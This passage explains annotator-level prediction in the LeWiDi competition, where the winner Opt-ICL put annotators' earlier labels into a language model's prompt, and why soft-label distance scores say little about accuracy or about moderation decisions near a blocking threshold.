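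The LeWiDi competition had a second task, in which systems received an annotator's identity and predicted that person's label. The three best systems on the soft-label task all predicted individual annotators' labels first and built their soft labels from those predictions. The winner, Opt-ICL, put as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible into a language model's prompt. These examples improved its predictions a lot, while information such as age and gender made almost no difference. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model.

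Systems predicted individual annotators' labels much better with a few familiar annotators than with many. In the paraphrase data, the same four people rated all 500 pairs of questions, and the best system was off by an average of 0.8 points on the 11-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. In the irony data, which had 506 annotators, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. It was the only system to beat that baseline by a significant margin.

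All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether a system can predict the judgments of people absent from its training data, as most of a platform's users are. A team using annotator-level prediction also has to store an identifier with every vote and collect enough labels from each person.

### From a distance to a decision

A soft score doesn't measure how often a classifier is wrong. In the table for classifier P, three ways of setting its confidence gave average Manhattan distances of 0.28, 0.37 and 0.71, but its accuracy against the majority label was 88% each time. A soft accuracy of 93% doesn't mean that the model labels 93% of answers correctly either, even though soft accuracy looks more like an error rate. The team needs to report ordinary accuracy as well.

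A soft label also doesn't determine what to do with an item. If the cautious model predicts that 60% of annotators would call the answer harmful, a platform still has to decide whether that is enough to block it. If the platform blocks answers that at least 50% of people find harmful, it will block this one whichever model it uses. If it requires 75%, it will block the answer under the confident model and show it under the cautious one. The 67% vote share supports showing it.

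The average distance over a whole test set is a poor measure of performance near such a cut-off. A model's probabilities can be very close to the vote shares on most items and still fall on the wrong side of 75% for many of the items near it. A platform with a 75% rule can check this by counting how often the model's probability and the vote share fall on opposite sides of 75%. It will need more than three votes per item, because with three annotators only a unanimous vote exceeds 75%.
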